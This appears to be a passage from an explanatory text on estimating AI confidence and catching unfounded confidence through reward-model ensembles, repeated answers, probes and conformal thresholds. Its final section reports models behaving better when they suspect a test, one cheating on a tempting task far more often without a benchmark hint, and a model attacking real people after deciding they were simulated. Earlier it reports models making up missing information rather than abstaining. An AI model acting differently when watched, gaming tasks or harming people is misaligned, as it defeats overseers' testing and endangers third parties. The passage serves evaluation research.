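| Figure stated after ordinary RLVR | 0.339 | 0.612 | 0.723 | 0.612 |
| Figure stated after RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.172 | 0.559 | 0.843 | 0.717 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |

Every measure got worse on the factual questions. A developer who had tested only on mathematics would have considered three of the four fairly reliable. Ni and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the factual questions, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline came from missing feedback and how much from harder questions.

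A model that passes on one slice can still fail on another. If the developer of the plant-watering robot had withheld feedback on half of a room of ordinary plants, the robot would have passed almost perfectly and still watered the cacti. Passing shows that the model extrapolates correctly across the difference between that slice and the rest of the data, but unjudged inputs may differ in some other way.

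The lender has this problem even with a well-chosen slice. Somebody approved those low-scoring applicants, perhaps because of a good interview that isn't in the data. The refused applicants with the same scores may be riskier.

Testing more slices helps, but slowly. Suppose a model passes on ten slices, and assume, generously, that these are a random sample of the kinds of input it will meet. A model that fails on 26% of such slices would still pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%. Adding questions to each slice would not lower that figure, because it depends on the number of slices tested.

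### Disagreement between models

Training several models on the same data can show where the data leave the answer open. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) examined how far reward models can be trusted. They trained ten reward models on one dataset with identical settings and had each score a correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Any one of the models would have given its score with no sign of doubt, so the spread provides information that a single model can't.

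The method misses errors that all the models share, as with the robot's 500 reward models. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 2, but ten reward models score it between 6.8 and 7.2 because it is long and the raters in the dataset liked long answers. The models agree closely, but all of them are about 5 points too high.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a policy is less likely to end up worse than its starting point if training gives less weight to scores that vary a lot. In their example with three possible responses, an ordinary policy had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking a response at random, while a policy that took the variation into account had a 0.15% chance. But they assume that each score is the true score plus random noise that averages to zero, so the proof doesn't cover reward models that all overrate the same response. In that case, a policy trained this way would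 favor the overrated response too.

Disagreement among models is therefore a better sign of unfounded confidence than agreement is of well-founded confidence. In the garden experiment, disagreement correctly flagged plants on which the robot had never received feedback. Unjudged inputs are harder to detect when every model makes the same natural-looking extrapolation. Models that start from the same pretrained network, as Banerjee and colleagues' ten did, probably share more errors than models built separately.

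### Agreement between repeated answers

Asking one model the same question many times takes less compute. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this method, which groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers name Paris, even in different words, the confidence is 70%.

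Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question exposes unfounded confidence when the model guesses differently each time, but not when it repeats the same guess. In Ni and colleagues' test, average agreement fell from 74% on mathematics to 63% on factual questions, while accuracy fell from 64% to 31%, so the model gave many wrong answers consistently.

Even so, agreement had the highest AUROC in the table on the factual questions, which made it useful for choosing which answers to check first, though not for estimating how many were wrong. It took 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.37 seconds for a single answer.

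Training may further weaken agreement between repeated answers as a sign that they are right. Ma and colleagues found that RLVR concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. Repeated answers will therefore agree more often, whether or not they are right.

### Probes of internal states

A neural network computes long lists of numbers on its way to an answer, and these can contain information that the answer leaves out. A *probe* is a small model that reads them. The simplest kind computes

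confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers at one layer of the network, σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the result predicts whether the answer is right.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used probes on reasoning models working on unsolvable mathematics problems. The problems came from Synthetic Unanswerable Math, which Song, Shi and Zhao made for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by altering solvable problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked necessary information, but the five models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. On the rest, they made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

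A probe trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems usually identified which kind a model was working on. Its accuracy rose during the reasoning and passed 80% by the end for most models. So the models' internal states contained information about whether a problem was solvable, even when their final answers did not.

In a second experiment, the researchers interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked why the problem had no answer. The models often identified the actual flaw, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned to spot the odd wording of altered problems. However, by asking this, the researchers revealed that there was a flaw, which made it easier to find.

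Liu and colleagues also monitored the signal during reasoning and nudged the model toward abstaining when the signal was strong. The weakest model's abstention rate on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only one percentage point. For this kind of error, the model already had much of the information needed to abstain.

Probes can also be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence on ordinary questions. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested probes that read the internal states of five open models after they answered. The probes' calibration error was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. Kale could test only the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because their developers don't give outsiders access to the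 internal states.

### Whether probes transfer to new subjects

A probe is also trained on judged inputs, so its output on unjudged inputs is another extrapolation. Kale tested this with a second predictor, which reads the model's internal states before it answers and learns to predict the confidence the first probe would give afterwards. The second predictor worked on new datasets within the same subject area, but did substantially worse when Kale trained it in one area, such as factual questions, and used it in another, such as mathematics.

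Ni and colleagues had more success. They trained a small network to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using the model's internal states during its training on mathematics. One version had a calibration error of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on the factual questions. On those factual questions, agreement between answers had an error of 0.322, and RLCR had an error of 0.354.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because a constant estimate of 35% would have had an average error of about 0.13 on the five factual datasets, where accuracy ranged from 11% to 57%. But the probe was trained on mathematics, where the model was right 64% of the time, and nothing in that training indicated that 35% would be a good estimate for factual questions. Its average confidence was between 33% and 44% on three of the datasets, so it did respond to the change of subject. A second version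 of the probe had an AUROC of 0.726 on factual questions, down from 0.896 on mathematics but well above the 0.5 of a constant estimate.

Several differences might explain why one method transferred and the other did not. Ni and colleagues read the model's internal states after it answered, while Kale's predictor had only the question. Kale also used at most 500 training examples, far fewer than Ni and colleagues used. The variety of the examples may matter too. When Ni and colleagues trained an identical network only on answers from the finished model, its error on the factual questions was 0.176, compared with 0.104 for the network that also learned from the model's earlier, more frequent mistakes.

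A developer could not have predicted which outcome to expect from a probe's results on mathematics. To find out, the developer has to judge some answers in the new subject, which means starting a random audit.

### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold turns any confidence signal into a rule for abstaining, with a guarantee on the error rate. The developer first has people judge a set of answers, called the calibration set. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the errors among the answers whose confidence meets it and calculates a 95% upper limit on the error rate. The developer then chooses the loosest threshold whose upper limit is within the maximum error rate they will accept.

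Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 10% and 300 judged answers pass a threshold. If 20 of them are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is just under 10% and the threshold qualifies. If 25 are wrong, the limit is above 11%, so the developer has to try a stricter threshold, although the observed error rate is only 8.3%. With only 25 judged answers, no threshold can qualify, because a model with a 10% error rate would still get all 25 right 7% of the time.

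The guarantee covers new cases that are exchangeable with the calibration set, as in Pan and colleagues' ranges for reward models. Salem and colleagues tested what happens when they are not, using three small language models and a budget of 10%:

| Change after calibration | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard questions rose from a third to half of the total | Errors exceeded the budget in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B |
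| A new prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% of Qwen's answers were wrong |
| Threshold moved from MMLU-Pro to ARC, a set of school science questions | Llama answered 28.8% of the questions; Qwen and Gemma answered none |
| Threshold moved from one trivia collection (NQ Open) to another (TriviaQA) | No answers |

The rule can therefore allow too many errors or make a model abstain too often. After the change of prompt, it let through twice as many errors as the budget allowed. On the science questions, it made two models abstain from everything, though both could answer many of them within the budget when the researchers used science questions to set the threshold. Abstaining from everything is safe but useless, and a developer can't tell in advance which failure to expect.

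Salem and colleagues conclude from the trivia result that the two collections are too different for a threshold to transfer. But thresholds set on up to 500 judged answers from TriviaQA itself also certified nothing, so the models may have been unable to meet the budget there.

If the developer knows which groups might become more common, a separate threshold for each group can help. With separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, Qwen and Llama never exceeded the budget in the test with more hard questions, and Gemma exceeded it in 11% of trials. A fairly small number of new judgments also solves the problem. Llama answered 28% of the science questions after calibration on 50 of them, 56% after 100 and 70% after 500. But calibration requires someone to judge answers of the new kind, so the method can't certify anything about inputs that nobody can judge.

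### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not a developer is checking it. Recent models often notice that a situation might be a test. When the UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

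A model can recognize that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the first *evaluation awareness* and the second *evaluation invariance*. When Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states, it linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

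One way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the hint, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The 34% may also underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, since it may have suspected one without the hint.

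When a model often suspects it is being tested, a clean record in staged tests is much weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. In an extreme case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects a test in 96% of 300 staged cases, only the other 12 show how it would behave in real use. With 95% confidence, 12 clean results put the rate of bad behavior below about 22%, whereas 300 such results would put it below about 1%.

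Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting isn't real. A model that is wrong about which situations are real may act the same way outside a test.

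Developers don't know how often models suspect they are being tested, because the suspicion may not appear in the models' output. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Random audits of real use largely avoid the problem of models detecting tests, provided the auditor picks the cases after the model has finished them. The selection then can't affect the model's behavior. If the model treats 30% of its ordinary cases as possible tests, it will have treated about 30% of the audited cases that way too, so the audit's estimate still describes its ordinary work. These audits can't begin until people are using the model, so a developer deciding whether to release it has to rely on staged tests.
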